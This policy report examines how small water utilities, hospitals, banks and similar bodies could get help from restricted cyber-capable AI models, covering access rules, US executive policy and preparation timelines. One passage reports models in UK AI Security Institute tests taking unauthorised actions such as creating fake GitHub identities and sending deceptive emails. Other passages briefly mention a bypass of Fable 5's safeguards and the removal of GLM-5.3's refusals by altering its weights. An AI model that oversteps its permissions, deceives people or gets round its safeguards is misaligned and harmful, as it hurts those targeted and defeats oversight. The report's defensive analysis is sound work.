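Warnings protect only against dangers that somebody has already noticed, and they fail when nobody acts on them, as with the federal warning a few days before the July attacks. Senders can find out whether recipients acted by asking them to confirm what they have done. A bad patch is easier to notice. In 2024, a faulty CrowdStrike update disrupted airports around the world. Any institution that installs patches quickly should therefore know how to reverse them and how to work without the system for a day.

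### The case for hands-on help

Cleaveland, of UC Berkeley, argues against relying on free tools and credits, partly because many community organisations already postpone ordinary updates for lack of time and expertise. She thinks it unrealistic to expect them to train and run their own AI agents. Her main evidence for hands-on help is a study by the Cyber Readiness Institute, a nonprofit that trains small organisations. She writes that water utilities with a human coach were three times as likely to complete a security programme as those that worked alone.

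The institute started the study in 2023 with the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, and Microsoft sponsored it. Each utility appointed an employee as its "cyber leader", who took free online lessons on passwords, software updates, fraudulent emails and file storage. A coach met the cyber leader regularly to answer questions and help with the paperwork. To finish, a utility had to train its employees and submit security policies, an equipment list and a plan for responding to an attack.

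According to Microsoft's *Water Utilities Need Cyber Support*, 113 utilities expressed interest in the programme, 72 began it and 43 finished. Twelve of the 72 chose not to have a coach. Microsoft gives a completion rate of 76.7 per cent for utilities with a coach and 23.3 per cent for those without. The first rate is 3.3 times the second, which is where Cleaveland's "three times" comes from. The Cyber Readiness Institute's *Beyond the Tap* claims that completion was "over 300% higher" with a coach, but even on these figures it was about 230 per cent higher.

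The percentages do not fit the counts, however. If twelve utilities had no coach, 60 had one, and 76.7 per cent of 60 is 46, more than the 43 utilities that finished. 23.3 per cent of twelve is also not a whole number. The two percentages add up to exactly 100, as two shares of the same group would, but the completion rates of two separate groups would do so only by coincidence.

The percentages match 33 and 10 of the 43 utilities that finished. If they were calculated that way, the utilities without coaches did better, with 10 of 12 finishing (83 per cent) compared with 33 of the 60 that had coaches (55 per cent). The percentages also match 46 and 14 of the 60 coached utilities, perhaps under a looser definition of finishing, but then they would not cover the uncoached ones. Only Microsoft and the institute can settle this. Until they do, the claim, which Cybersecurity Dive has also repeated,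 is too uncertain to rely on.

Even if the percentages are correct, they are weak evidence, because a group of twelve is very small and the utilities chose whether to have a coach. Those that declined may have been more experienced or less committed. The Cyber Readiness Institute's *Resiliency for Water Utilities Pilot Interim Report* also gives completion rates of 72 per cent for an earlier pilot with coaches, and 11 and 41 per cent for two pilots without them. This suggests that coaching helps people finish, though the participants may have differed in other ways. One participant in the water study said she had finished only because she felt accountable to her coach.

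The study also measured completion and opinions, not security. More than 90 per cent of the 57 survey respondents said they understood the basics better, and a similar share said they were likely to act on the training. The published results include no check on whether utilities had taken controllers off the internet or changed their passwords, and nobody knows whether the 43 utilities are any harder to attack. Completing the training still has some value, because a utility is better off with a list of its equipment and a plan for responding to an attack.

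The survey's answers about obstacles may be the best evidence for hands-on help. When asked what might stop them from acting on the training, respondents mentioned a lack of security staff 26 times, a lack of money 24 times and a lack of guidance only 13 times. A coach mostly provides guidance, but many of these utilities seem to need someone to log in to the firewall and change the settings. Microsoft itself recommends experts who can help configure systems. Cleaveland's conclusion is therefore plausible, but the study did not test this kind of help, which would matter most.

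### Whether visits can reach enough institutions

One objection to hands-on help is that people cannot visit tens of thousands of institutions in time. The Cyber Readiness Institute itself writes that the gap in the water sector is "too wide for bespoke, expensive solutions to fill". Its study aimed to engage up to 200 utilities in two years, and 72 took part. By September 2024, 59 had begun, so if the final figures cover both phases, only 13 joined in the second phase, which had a goal of 150.

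Recruitment was difficult even though the programme was free. Phone calls to more than 1,100 utilities led only a handful to start, and participants recruited by trusted associations were more likely to finish. Participants also had trouble finding the time. The institute had estimated an hour a week for about six weeks, but most needed much longer. Microsoft's *New findings show how hands-on support can improve water sector cybersecurity* (2026) announced that the programme would continue permanently, which keeps help available but does not give utilities more time to use it.

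How many specialists the country would need depends on how long they stay. About 45,000 of the 50,000 community water systems serve 10,000 people or fewer. Suppose each gets a single visit of five working days, and a specialist can spend 200 days a year on visits:

45,000 systems × 5 days ÷ 200 days = 1,125 specialists for one year

If a specialist costs $150,000 a year including travel, the visits would cost about $169 million, less than twice Anthropic's original $100 million in credits. Permanent support of two days a month for each system would require 5,400 specialists every year for the water sector alone. These figures rest on illustrative assumptions, and finding 1,125 people for the visits who understand both computer networks and pumps might be harder than paying them. Ee and Kraprayoon warn that training skilled people could take years.

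The objection is therefore strong against permanent hands-on help for everyone, but much weaker against a single visit to the institutions that need it most. The visitor should do jobs that need someone on site and stay done for a while. For a water utility, these would include taking controllers off the open internet, setting strong passwords, listing the equipment and practising manual operation. The visitor could also connect the utility to a provider and a source of warnings, which would then take over most of the routine work.

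Visiting specialists could use AI themselves, so the utility would benefit from a model without having to learn how to use it. Ee and Kraprayoon suggest sending engineers with AI expertise to work alongside operators, as the software company Palantir does for its military and intelligence customers. A model could turn photographs of equipment labels into an inventory, or draft a plan for the operator to correct. If this cut each visit from five days to three, 675 specialists could do the work of 1,125.

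Visits also carry risks. A contractor may later reopen a remote connection for convenience, so someone should check again after a few months. Visitors may also repeat the same mistake at every utility they visit, much as contractors had given several of the July victims similar network set-ups. A visitor who keeps the passwords of 40 utilities on one laptop puts all of them at risk if that laptop is compromised.

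### Matching help to institutions

Most institutions need a combination of these kinds of support. Access to the model should go mainly to organisations that can change the code or whose specialists protect many other organisations. The rest need the model's results and enough human help to act on them. The following table gives a suggested starting point for each type of institution. Planners should depart from it in unusual cases, such as a town that employs its own security engineer.

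| Institution | Start with | Then add | Sign that the help is failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software or equipment vendor | Direct use of the model | Engineers to check findings and write repairs | Findings pile up without patches |
| Volunteer open-source maintainers | Direct use, mainly to write and test patches | A person to share the work | The backlog grows |
| Small water utility | A visit to secure remote access and practise manual operation | Early warnings; monitoring by a provider that knows industrial equipment | Controllers are back on the open internet |
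| Small electric cooperative | A managed security provider shared with other cooperatives | Early warnings about substation equipment | A test intrusion goes unnoticed |
| Rural hospital | A managed security provider | Patches from device makers; UPGRADE's tools if they prove reliable | Critical updates still wait for months |
| Community bank or credit union | Early warnings and patches, with model access for its core banking company | Monitoring by a provider | The supplier cannot say which flaws it has fixed |
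| Local government or school district | A managed security provider or shared service hub | A visit to set up multi-factor authentication; model access for major suppliers | Nobody answers the provider's calls |
| Small charity | A short visit to secure accounts and settings | Automatic updates and hosted services | Former employees can still log in |

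## Who admits small institutions, and what security they must show

Every organisation that gets a restricted model is another place from which it can leak. At least one group has already used a restricted model without authorisation. Suppose thieves take over one account in a thousand each year. With one account for each of 200 member organisations, there would be one theft every five years. With one for each of the 50,000 community water systems, there would be 50 a year, and probably more, because small utilities protect their accounts less well than Apple or JPMorganChase. The institutions that most need help are therefore the least able to meet the conditions that keep a dangerous model safe.

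Even an honest user has to supervise the model. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute recorded 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations during its security tests, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026). Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. They included creating fake identities on the code-sharing site GitHub and sending deceptive emails. The institute had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off key safeguards, so ordinary customers are less likely to have this problem. But it happened even to specialists, and a small utility might not notice it.

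### The conditions and a utility with one technician

The 2025 report on differential access proposes four baseline conditions for anyone who wants a model with advanced cyber capabilities. The table's last column applies them to an imaginary water utility with one technician.

| Condition | What the applicant must show | The utility with one technician |
|---|---|---|
| Security | Moderately mature protection and no history of malicious behaviour | Has no such history, but probably fails on protection |
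| Compliance | No major regulatory violations, and adherence to security standards | May have no violations, but has no mandatory security standard to point to |
| Monitoring | A way to oversee how staff use the model and to respond to threats | Fails, because the only user would also be the only supervisor |
| Incidents | A record of resolving security incidents | Fails if it has never detected one |

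The last condition can oddly favour institutions that have been attacked. Braham lost control of its pump in July and recovered within hours, so on paper it has a better record than a neighbouring town that nobody attacked. The report suggests choosing among applicants that meet the baseline by looking at security certificates, AI policies, staff with AI expertise and membership of a group that shares warnings. Most small water systems do not belong to WaterISAC, so they would do badly on membership too.

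The conditions are still reasonable because they protect everyone outside the programme, including other small utilities. A developer that waived them out of sympathy would put others at risk. It makes more sense to limit what an account can do, so that weak security matters less, or to admit another organisation on the utility's behalf.

### Promoting, managing and denying access

The 2025 report recommends stricter limits on access to more capable models. It suggests measuring capability on a scale from the UK AI Security Institute, which runs from 0 (no cyber skill) to 6 (the skill of a well-resourced state). A developer should rate a model by its highest score on any skill, so a model that scores 2 on one skill and 5 on another is a 5. The developer then chooses one of three approaches or combines them.

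The "promote access" approach suits models with modest capabilities. The developer makes the model widely available and encourages defenders to use it, for instance by offering funding or technical help. Criminals can use it too, but they gain little that they could not get elsewhere.

Under "manage access", the developer checks who its users are and decides what each can do with the model. In the report's example, makers of operating systems and large security companies get the full model with minimal safeguards. Smaller security companies and independent researchers can use it to write code that demonstrates a flaw, but not to plan an attack on a particular target. Everyone else gets a version with safeguards against dual-use security work.

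"Deny by default" is for the most dangerous models, such as one that would give a criminal group the abilities of a state. The developer admits only a few defenders. The report proposes that other organisations still benefit, either from tools with reduced capabilities or from a service in which the model's operator tests their defences. It also warns against admitting too few defenders, because everyone else would be unprepared if an attacker stole or built a similar model.

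None of these approaches lets the utility with one technician use a powerful model directly. It could have an account for a weaker model, or for one that refuses much of the security work. Under the strictest approach, it would depend entirely on tools and services from others.

### Anthropic's small group and OpenAI's tiers

Anthropic's initial access policy was close to "deny by default" because it wanted better safeguards against the most dangerous outputs before offering Mythos-class models at scale. The concern, as Just Security explains, is that such a model could enable many more governments and criminal groups to carry out high-end hacking operations.

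OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber was closer to "manage access". It admitted a wider range of users, in tiers, after checking their identity. Just Security describes both programmes as ways to give defenders a head start, so the two companies seem to have disagreed mainly about how many defenders to equip and how quickly. This fits the view of International Monetary Fund experts that OpenAI expected attacks to grow anyway.

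A small utility can pass an identity check much more easily than it can prove that its network is secure, but the check protects against less. It can stop an anonymous criminal from signing up, but not one who takes over a technician's laptop after the utility has been admitted.

Anthropic has since introduced tiers of its own. Under the rules of 6 October, a small institution would most plausibly apply for Defense Access, the first level. Its safeguards stopped nearly all the attacks in Anthropic's trials, so a stolen account at this level would be much less useful to a criminal than one with Red Team Access. Anthropic can therefore reasonably vet applicants for it less strictly. Small institutions should ask for the lowest level that meets their needs, and they may need no special access to check passwords and settings.

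### What Executive Order 14409 says

In June 2026, the US government took a role in deciding who gets early access. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, covers small institutions in one section and early access in another.

Section 2 of the order directs the homeland security secretary, acting through CISA, to "facilitate access" to cybersecurity tools and services for federal agencies, states, local governments and operators of essential services, such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. The tools can include covered frontier models, which the director of the National Security Agency designates because of their advanced cyber capabilities. The order includes these models only "where appropriate" and does not define the phrase.

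Section 3 calls for officials to design a voluntary framework with AI developers. A developer can find out whether its model is covered, give the government access for up to 30 days before anyone else, and help the government select "trusted partners" for early access. The purpose is partly to strengthen critical infrastructure, but the text doesn't require any trusted partner to be small, so a list of ten large banks and cloud companies would satisfy it.

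The order also creates no right enforceable in court, and it depends on money Congress has already approved. It directs officials to look for grants, but only for applicants that develop AI to detect vulnerabilities, and few town governments do that. Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says it is unclear how the government would fund the expanded services for states and local authorities.

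Early access may also be rare. David Sacks, a former White House adviser, wrote that the framework was only for models with a "meaningful step-change in cyber capabilities", not for incremental versions, according to Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* (2026). Several small improvements can add up to a large one. For example, Mythos 5.2 did clearly better than Mythos 5.1 in Anthropic's test on known flaws, but officials might regard it as an incremental version.

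### Progress by December 2026

CISA started with the federal government. IANS Research's *CISA Moving Quickly to Implement New AI Executive Order* (2026) reports that in June its acting director, Nick Andersen, promised federal partners access to specific AI platforms within days. CISA's deadline for helping small institutions was 2 July. By December, there was no public sign that a rural hospital, community bank or local utility had received a covered model because of the executive order.

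#### The Gold Eagle clearinghouse

The order also called for a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of patches. The clearinghouse, named Gold Eagle, opened on 14 July. It is part of the Treasury, with support from the Pentagon, the Department of Homeland Security and CISA (The Record, *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*). AI developers and providers of essential services use it to share the flaws they find and avoid duplicating work (Reuters, *US to launch AI and cybersecurity coordination group, White House says*). The White House would not name the companies involved (Gold, 2026, *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse*), so a small utility cannot tell whether its suppliers take part.

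According to Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026), reports in Gold Eagle enter VINCE, a system at Carnegie Mellon University where software and AI analyse and rank them. The university's coordination centre, CERT/CC, can then contact the makers of the affected software and arrange disclosure.

Small institutions would benefit afterwards, when the clearinghouse could tell operators which patches matter most and suggest other protection for equipment they cannot patch. Dan Lorenc, who runs the software security company Chainguard, called this kind of advice "a really important role for the government". If the advice is public, a utility can use it without being a member or passing a security check.

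It is uncertain how much of this work Gold Eagle can do. Katie Moussouris, who runs the company Luta Security, said CERT/CC had too few analysts for a programme of this size, so reports could wait for weeks or months. Lorenc expected most people to keep reporting flaws directly to software makers.

Moussouris also objected to the Treasury's leadership, because researchers and software makers have built decades of trust with CERT/CC and CISA but not with the Treasury. Community banks may benefit more from Treasury leadership than water utilities or hospitals. In the White House (2026) announcement, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke mostly about protecting financial institutions. Alex Stamos, the security chief at Corridor, saw no need for a new government body and wanted the administration to restore CISA's staff and partnerships instead. Stamos has a commercial interest because Corridor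 sells AI security tools, but the order also put CISA in charge of helping small institutions.

#### The unpublished framework

Officials finished the voluntary framework by early August but did not publish it. The NSA's test for covered models and the threshold are both classified, and the government shares the threshold only with developers and researchers "as appropriate" (Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026)). The framework itself is not classified, but an official quoted by The Next Web said "that doesn’t mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft.

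Sources told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the framework covers only closed models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but does not clearly define either criterion. The sources did not know who the trusted partners would be. A hospital therefore cannot find out which models are covered, whether its software supplier has early access, or how to apply.

The framework excludes open-weight models, which anyone can run without the developer's controls. If an open-weight developer published a Mythos-class model, the framework would give defenders no early access to it. A planner would have to use a closed model of similar strength to prepare for that release.

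On 4 October, President Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate the government's dealings with critical infrastructure, AI companies and civil society groups. *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026) reports that CISA had no visible part in it. This makes it even less clear which official a rural hospital should contact.

### The dispute over who selects

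Rebeca Romero Rainey, the president of the community bankers' association, welcomed the order and thanked the administration for recognising community banks as critical infrastructure and for adopting parts of the association's plan, according to American Banker's *Trump's AI order gives small banks access to new AI models*. The headline overstates the order, which tells agencies to make access easier but does not guarantee it. Still, the banks can cite their mention in the order when they ask CISA for help.

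Before the order, Anthropic decided who got access to Mythos. Just Security reports that European allies questioned why a private American company was making decisions so consequential for their national security. Anthropic has some claim to the role, because it knows the model best and would take much of the blame for a leak. But it cannot easily know which towns have only one water source, and it has a commercial interest in pleasing its largest customers. A hospital it turned down would also have nobody to appeal to.

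The government answers to voters, but it has not always favoured wider access. Just Security reports that the administration was resisting Anthropic's plan to admit another 70 organisations in the spring. Mondaq points out that the order effectively gives the government a say in who gets early access. Voters cannot judge how it uses that influence while the rules are secret. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a Washington nonprofit, objected that the rulebook would not work if only technology companies knew its contents. Lori Trahan, a member of Congress, wants a civilian agency to oversee advanced AI in public, instead of the national security agencies.

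Some critics fear that the voluntary review will become compulsory in practice. Kristian Stout of the International Center for Law & Economics largely approved of the order but warned that it could create a barrier that favours established companies. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*, explain how this might happen. Companies that stay out could find it harder to win government contracts or become trusted partners, while those that take part may need staff with security clearances. OpenAI can meet that requirement more easily than a start-up can. Nolan reports that smaller and open-source developers also worry that customers will prefer "government-approved" closed models. If these developers lost business, rural hospitals could have fewer products to choose from and pay higher prices.

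Other critics think the terms are too weak. Mark Montgomery, who runs the AI company Kyield, called voluntary compliance "nothing more than theater". Brendan Steinhauser of the nonprofit Alliance for Secure AI wants Congress to make the review mandatory. The Congressional Research Service warns of gaps if major developers decline to take part or if officials define covered models too narrowly. In October, Senators Cantwell and Rounds urged the administration to require safety standards and independent testing (Johnson (2026), in *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security*).

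Both groups could be right, since the framework may put heavy pressure on companies that want federal contracts and none on others. But even a mandatory review would not admit any small utilities, because it only governs what developers show the government. Small institutions would gain more from published selection rules, a deadline for decisions and a way to appeal.

Dividing the decision would also help. Developers could set the security conditions, because they understand how their models might leak. State health, water and banking officials could nominate institutions, because they know more about local needs. A developer could then reject a nominee only for stated security reasons, and would have to say what the nominee could do to qualify.

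### Institutions outside the United States

Institutions in other countries have even less influence over these decisions. Joachim Nagel of Germany's central bank called for all institutions to have access to Mythos, both to keep competition fair and to reduce the risk of misuse, according to Retail Banker International. The second reason is surprising, because developers restrict access to prevent misuse. He may have meant that attackers would find fewer weak targets if every bank could search for its own flaws.

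That argument works better for banks with security teams than for small institutions, whose accounts would be easier to steal. Sharing the model's findings equally would achieve much of what Nagel wants with less risk.

India tried an approach that small institutions elsewhere could copy. The National Payments Corporation of India, which runs shared payment systems for the country's banks, sought early access for itself and a few banks to look for weaknesses before Mythos spread. One obstacle was that Mythos runs on tightly controlled servers in the United States, which makes it hard to test with Indian data. Hospitals outside the United States could have the same problem with patient records.

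American policy adds to the uncertainty. In August, it was unclear whether any foreign government could become a trusted partner. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that the European Union declined to comment and the United Kingdom did not respond. The June export directive showed that Washington could cut off foreign users without warning. A foreign utility should therefore be able to keep working if it loses access to the model.

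Just Security recommends an American strategy that gives allies meaningful access to defensive AI. That might help Germany, but poorer countries such as Vanuatu have little to bargain with. They would probably gain most from suppliers fixing their own products, since a controller patch that works in the United States also works in Vanuatu, though someone there would still have to install it.

### Admitting one organisation on behalf of many

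A developer can avoid much of the conflict between need and security by admitting a supplier or sector body on behalf of small institutions. Suppose a company maintains the control systems of 300 water utilities. It meets the security conditions once, and its engineers then run the model on the shared software and on each utility's settings, check the results, and send each utility a patch or a list of changes. The utilities have no accounts, so their technicians never have to show that they can supervise a powerful model.

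If companies of this size served all 50,000 community water systems, about 167 of them would need accounts. At one theft per thousand accounts a year, thieves would take over an account about once every six years, compared with 50 times a year if every utility had its own. But each theft could expose information about 300 utilities. The average number of utilities exposed each year would be about the same:

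50,000 accounts × 0.001 × 1 utility = 50 utilities a year

167 accounts × 0.001 × 300 utilities ≈ 50 utilities a year

The arrangement therefore makes it much less likely that the wrong people will get access to the model. It reduces the risk to the utilities' own information only if the company guards its account better than they would. A specialist company probably would, but a developer should check before admitting one.

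Thieves would also have more reason to target the company, because it would hold a list of unrepaired weaknesses at hundreds of utilities. Moussouris makes the same objection to Gold Eagle's database, where hackers could find unpatched flaws in many products at once. The company should keep each utility's findings separate and delete the details once the utility has fixed the problem. If the developer suspended the company's account, all 300 utilities would lose the help together, so a region should have a second company that can take over.

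Sector bodies have the advantage that small institutions already know them. The American Public Power Association, which represents local utilities, has started its own cybersecurity effort alongside Gold Eagle, according to S&P Global. A developer could admit such an association, or the security provider it chooses, and let that organization work out what each member needs.

A sector association works for its members, and the neediest institutions may not belong to one. It may also focus on the large members that contribute most of its budget. A supplier has a similar incentive to help its biggest customers first. Developers should therefore admit an association only if it promises to help non-members in its sector, and a supplier only if it promises to send urgent fixes to its smallest customers on the same day as its largest.

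## How long the preparation window needs to be

A supplier that spends a month proving its security to a developer has a month less to look for flaws, and its customers still have to install the fixes. Whether a head start is long enough depends on how long these steps take in total and on when attackers get a comparable model.

### The adaptation buffer

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, calls this period an "adaptation buffer" in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. She argues that the first model with a new capability is expensive to build, but the cost of matching it then falls quickly. A government can track the few companies that build the most advanced models, but to keep a given level of hacking skill from criminals, it would have to watch more people and machines every year. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear weapon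 needed less and less uranium, until anyone with a large plot of land came under suspicion.

She concludes that nobody can withhold such a capability for long without very invasive controls, so society should use the delay to prepare. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) had made a similar case, defining adaptation as reducing the harm expected from a given capability once it has spread to a given extent.

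Accounts differ on when the buffer begins. In the Cognitive Revolution podcast episode *Helen Toner*, it runs from the first demonstration of a capability until that capability is widely accessible. In Toner's own essay, it begins earlier, as soon as there is a clear forecast. Her version is more useful to small institutions, because much of what they need to do requires no AI model. She suggests teaching infrastructure operators about the coming threats, helping them change their practices, and planning for recovery after a major attack, all of which could start before the model exists.

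Toner thinks that delaying wide availability a little and forecasting dangerous capabilities sooner could each lengthen the buffer. She warns that it may still be too short, particularly if infrastructure operators find it very hard to change how they work.

### A condition for a sufficient window

For a planner, the idea comes down to a simple condition. The window is long enough if

preparation window ≥ admission + finding + fixing + installing

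The preparation window closes when the developer makes the model generally available, a rival releases a comparable one, or someone publishes comparable open weights, whichever comes first. It could close sooner if the model is stolen.

The developer controls only the first date. If a rival publishes a comparable model in August, postponing general release from September to December gives defenders no extra time. So the left side of the condition is hard to change, and planners can usually do more about the right side.

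### The window in 2026

Glasswing's launch partners had 63 days between the announcement of Mythos Preview on 7 April and the general release of Fable 5 on 9 June. The power, water and health organisations that joined on 2 June had at most seven days, and some may have had none, because they first had to pass Anthropic's security checks.

These figures are too low if Fable 5's safeguards worked, because its classifiers sent cybersecurity requests to an older model. There were reasons to doubt the safeguards. On 2 June, Anthropic wrote that it had "yet to develop" the highly robust safeguards a general release would need, and that it knew of no one else who had. It released Fable 5 a week later, and within three days the government had intervened over a way to bypass the safeguards. But by Anthropic's account, the known workaround seems to have exposed fairly simple flaws. The safeguards probably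 kept most of the window open for organisations with Mythos. Small institutions without Mythos also gained time, but they didn't have the model to help them prepare.

Users can remove the safeguards from an open-weight model. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the Chinese company Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. It said it would hold back the weights for two weeks to strengthen its controls, because the model was so good at exploiting flaws. That schedule would put the release of the weights at about 28 August.

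| Glasswing members | Access announced | Days until Fable 5 | Days until GLM-5.3's weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch partners | 7 April | 63 | 143 |
| Power, water and health organisations | 2 June | 7 at most | 87 at most |

If GLM-5.3 is comparable to Mythos Preview, the last column is the better estimate. Anyone who relied on Mythos 5 could not use part of that time because of the suspension in June. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) puts the suspension at nineteen days, more than a fifth of the 87 days.

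GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview are close at writing exploits. In Anthropic's tests on part of the Chrome browser, GLM-5.3 produced working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, according to *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026). Anthropic's researchers also weakened GLM-5.3's refusals by altering its weights, and the model could still do most of its normal tasks. Anthropic has an interest in these results because it competes with Z.ai, which makes GLM-5.3. The security research firm Irregular found a larger gap in longer attacks. GLM-5.3 completed 3 of Irregular's 13 multi-stage scenarios at least once, a record for an openly available model but behind the leaders, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

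The Russian-language article *Открытая ИИ-модель GLM 5.3 научилась вскрывать браузер Firefox* (2026) describes a later test in which Epoch AI gave GLM-5.3 a version of Firefox and the public code changes made since that version came out. The model picked out the security fixes and combined the flaws they repaired into an attack that could read a file from the computer of anyone who visited a certain web page. It succeeded against all six Firefox releases between 17 September and 26 October, in 12 to 48 hours each time and for about $1,000. Each attack also needed an unpublished flaw, which the model rediscovered every time and Mozilla has since fixed. A similar attempt on Chrome cost about $100,000 and failed.

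After the main window closes, each new patch can open another window of a day or two. Firefox updates itself, but a gateway in a pumping station would usually go without the patch until someone installed it.

It is unclear how much it mattered that the window had closed. Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, argued in early autumn that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos had come out with open weights in April. By then, GLM-5.3 had been public for over a month with little visible effect. A wave of critical flaws in widely used software followed, which some called "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), Lambert largely stands by his view but admits to being nervous about it. He points out that an exploit is only one step in an attack. To use the Firefox flaw, for instance, a criminal would still have to get victims to visit the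 prepared page.

His argument is a good reason to keep preparing after the closing date. Attacks become cheaper from that day, but most institutions will not suffer one the same week. A utility that finishes a month late runs a real risk during that month, but it is still better off than one that gave up.

### How soon open-weight models catch up

Planners also need an estimate for the next model. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* finds that recent open-weight models perform about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap was six to ten months. Epoch AI finds an average lag of four months since January 2026, though on an index of general capability. Four to seven months after 7 April is early August to early November, and GLM-5.3's weights came out near the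 start of that range.

On 2 June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months, which meant December at the earliest. GLM-5.3 reached that level in less than three months. The forecast was about many companies and this is only one, but one company's model is enough for attackers.

The lag depends on the task. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* explains that AISI's lower estimate of the lag comes from 70 narrow tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, and its higher estimate comes from attacks on simulated networks. AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it is based on fewer scenarios. The simulations also had no active defenders.

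Other tests show the same pattern. The evaluation company Vals had models break into simulated company networks. Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*, citing WIRED, reports that a restricted OpenAI model met about 81 per cent of the objectives and an open-weight DeepSeek model 73 per cent. In the harder scenario, which required moving from one company's network to another's, the OpenAI model met 27 of 31 objectives and DeepSeek 21. An attempt cost $2 to $3 with DeepSeek and $17 to $46 with the OpenAI model. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* reports that two Chinese open-weight models matched or beat five closed ones from Google, xAI and OpenAI in a vendor's test on web applications with planted flaws.

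Planners for small institutions should assume four months, the low end of the range, because few towns have networks complicated enough to require a 32-step attack. The lag is also shrinking, so even four months may be too long an estimate for a model released in 2027.

### Proposed lengths

The proposals differ in who has the model during the period as well as in length.

| Proposal | Length | Who has access during it |
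|---|---|---|
| 2025 report on differential access | 90 days | Major software developers |
| May draft of Executive Order 14409 | Up to 90 days | US government |
| Executive Order 14409 as signed | Up to 30 days | US government |
| Request from some in industry | 14 days | US government |
| "Glasswing Standard", a forum proposal | 2 to 3 months | A fixed group of organisations |

The 2025 report gives a 90-day window as an example of a rule that AI developers could agree on. Software makers would have that time to search their own products for flaws, much as they now have 90 days to fix a flaw before its discoverer publishes it. The window covers only finding flaws and perhaps fixing them, with no added time for a clinic to install the fixes.

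The figures for the order come from BGR, a Washington lobbying firm. President Trump was due to sign the draft on 21 May but withdrew it, reportedly because he feared it would hold back American companies competing with Chinese models (Arnold & Porter, *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight*, 2026).

Sources disagree about whether the 30 days are followed by public release or by access for trusted partners. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* describes government previews of models before they "are released to the public". Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* says in one sentence that the period ends before "any wider release" and in another that it ends before trusted partners get access. Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity*, written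 by lawyers, also says that access for trusted partners comes next.

Section 3(b)(ii) of the order, as the White House published it, has developers give the government access for up to 30 days "before they plan to release such models to other trusted partners". This period therefore runs before any bank, utility or software maker gets the model. The order sets no minimum time between the partners' access and the public's, so a developer could comply fully and still give partners the model only one day before the public.

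Each day of government review may leave small partner institutions with one day less to prepare, because Z.ai and DeepSeek keep working while American officials test a model. If open weights arrive after 120 days and the government uses its full 30-day review period, partners have 90. The review would still help if officials used it to prepare warnings. But the period is voluntary and has no minimum, and the framework that should supply the details was still unpublished in mid-October, as Conner (2026) notes in *The Many Open Questions*.

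### Two timelines

Measured installation times vary widely. Windows patches reach 90 per cent of enrolled devices in about a week, while critical updates to hospital equipment take 491 days on average. There seems to be no comparable average for small water utilities, so the second timeline below is based mostly on assumptions.

The first timeline is for a large bank that repairs its own software, and the second is for a small utility that depends on the maker of its gateway device. The bank's timeline allows 14 days for a fix, which matches the average time open-source maintainers took to fix a serious flaw. The gateway's maker needs the same 14 days, plus a month to build the fix into its product and test it. The utility's technician comes once a quarter, so an update can wait up to 90 days to be installed.

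| Step | Large bank | Small utility and its supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Admission | 14 days | 30 days (supplier) |
| Finding and confirming flaws | 14 days | 21 days (supplier) |
| Fixing and testing | 14 days | 45 days (supplier) |
| Installing | 7 days | 90 days (utility) |
| Total | 49 days | 186 days |

A bank that started on 7 April would have finished on 26 May, two weeks before Fable 5 was released. If the supplier had started on 2 June, the utility would have been protected on 5 December, more than three months after GLM-5.3's weights came out. Even if the supplier had been in the first group, the utility would have been protected 43 days after the weights came out. None of the proposed windows would cover the 186 days the utility needs, and a window of 14 or 30 days would be too short even for the bank.

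The wait for the technician makes up nearly half of the utility's total. If someone had paid for a special visit within 14 days, the total would have fallen to 110 days. A supplier admitted in April would then have met the August date with a month to spare. One admitted in June would still have been 23 days late, unless Anthropic had also cut the security checks from 30 days to seven. That would have brought the total down to 87 days, with no room for delay.

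Shorter installation times would therefore help at least as much as a longer window, without requiring a developer to postpone anything. For hospital equipment, no realistic window would be enough. If every fix had been ready on 7 April 2026, an average wait of 491 days would have lasted until August 2027. Hospitals need ways to protect this equipment while they wait, such as separating it from the rest of the network.

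The utility's most urgent jobs take much less time because they don't need a model or a patch. Suppose an operator takes two weeks to hear a warning and ask for help, a specialist becomes available 30 days later, and it takes five days to take the controllers off the open internet and change the passwords. The total is 49 days, the same as for the bank.

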